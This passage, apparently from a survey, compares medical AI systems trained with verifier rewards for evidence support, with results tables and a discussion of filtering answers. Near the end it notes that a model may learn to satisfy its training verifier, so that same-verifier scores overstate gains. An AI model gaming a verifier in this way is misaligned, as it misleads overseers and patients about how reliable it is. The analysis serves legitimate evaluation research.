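Three other medical systems put verdicts in the reward. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to list likely diagnoses for heart patients in intensive care and give their reasoning, which an NLI model compared with the patient's record and retrieved documents. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained a model to search for evidence, summarize it with citations and answer an exam question. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain medical reports to patients.

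Each pair of figures compares training without the verifier's reward and with it. The EvidenceRL figures are for Llama 3.2 3B.

| System | Support | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 | refuted claims, 4.68% to 2.45% | no separate measure; HealthBench, 66.2 to 65.1 |
| EvidenceRL | grounding score, 0.564 to 0.770 | no measure for the text; F1 for the top three diagnoses, 0.575 to 0.545 |
| MedAgent-R1 | uncited or unsupported claims, 28.5% to 4.7% | F1 against physicians' lists of claims, 61.3 to 82.6 |
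| G-CARL | supported claims, 95.4% to 96.6% | checklist items covered, 64.1% to 72.2% |

In EvidenceRL, diagnoses became slightly less accurate as their grounding improved. In MedAgent-R1 and G-CARL, completeness rose along with support, possibly because of how their rewards were designed.

MedAgent-R1's reward sets a threshold for each claim in the summary, which must cite evidence that supports it with a score above 0.7. If any claim fails, the model gets no credit for a correct answer and receives a penalty. This could encourage short summaries. If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of sound claims, independently of one another, a summary of ten sound claims would fail 40% of the time, and one of three claims only 14%. But the model's F1 against the physicians' lists rose by 21 points to 82.6. Some of the gain may come from leaving out unnecessary claims, which F1 also rewards, but a score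 of 82.6 is possible only if the summaries contain at least 70% of the listed claims on average.

The HealthBench results are more mixed. MedAgent-R1 scored 64.5 for safety, compared with 51.3 for a version rewarded mainly for correct answers, but their comprehensiveness scores were almost the same (68.4 and 68.8). GPT-5.5 judged all these results. Two physicians checked 300 of the cited claims and found a similar difference in unsupported claims between the two versions.

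The training also made MedAgent-R1 depend more on the passages it retrieves. When Chen and colleagues replaced the evidence with irrelevant passages, its exam accuracy fell by 17 points, compared with 5 points for the version rewarded for correct answers. A system meant to use evidence should behave this way, but it also means that poor retrieval lowers its accuracy more.

In G-CARL, Xie and colleagues reward completeness directly by combining the share of valid claims with a coverage score that rises until the answer reaches a target number of valid claims for the case. A separate reward uses a checklist that a language model drafts and clinicians revise. Since the test also used checklists, the improvement in coverage partly shows that the model learned what was rewarded. Three clinicians who compared answers without knowing their source also preferred G-CARL's to those of two other trained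 versions, mainly for accuracy and meeting the patient's needs.

### Filtering answers from a model trained this way

A team that trains its answering model on the verifier's verdicts may still want to filter the finished answers. It would then need to reset the threshold using newly labelled answers, as with any change of answering model. If the drafts contain fewer errors, the team should expect a larger share of the verifier's flags to be false.

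If the same verifier is used for training and filtering, its error recall on the new answers will probably be lower, because training removes the errors it catches and leaves those it accepts. Its scores will also overstate the improvement. When EvidenceRL's 3-billion-parameter Llama model was scored by the verifier used in its training, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose by 30 percentage points. With an independent verifier, the largest rise for any of five models was 16 points. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller because the independent verifier lacked biomedical training, but the same pattern would appear if a model had learned to satisfy the verifier used in training. Filtering with a different verifier would have a better chance of catching the remaining errors.
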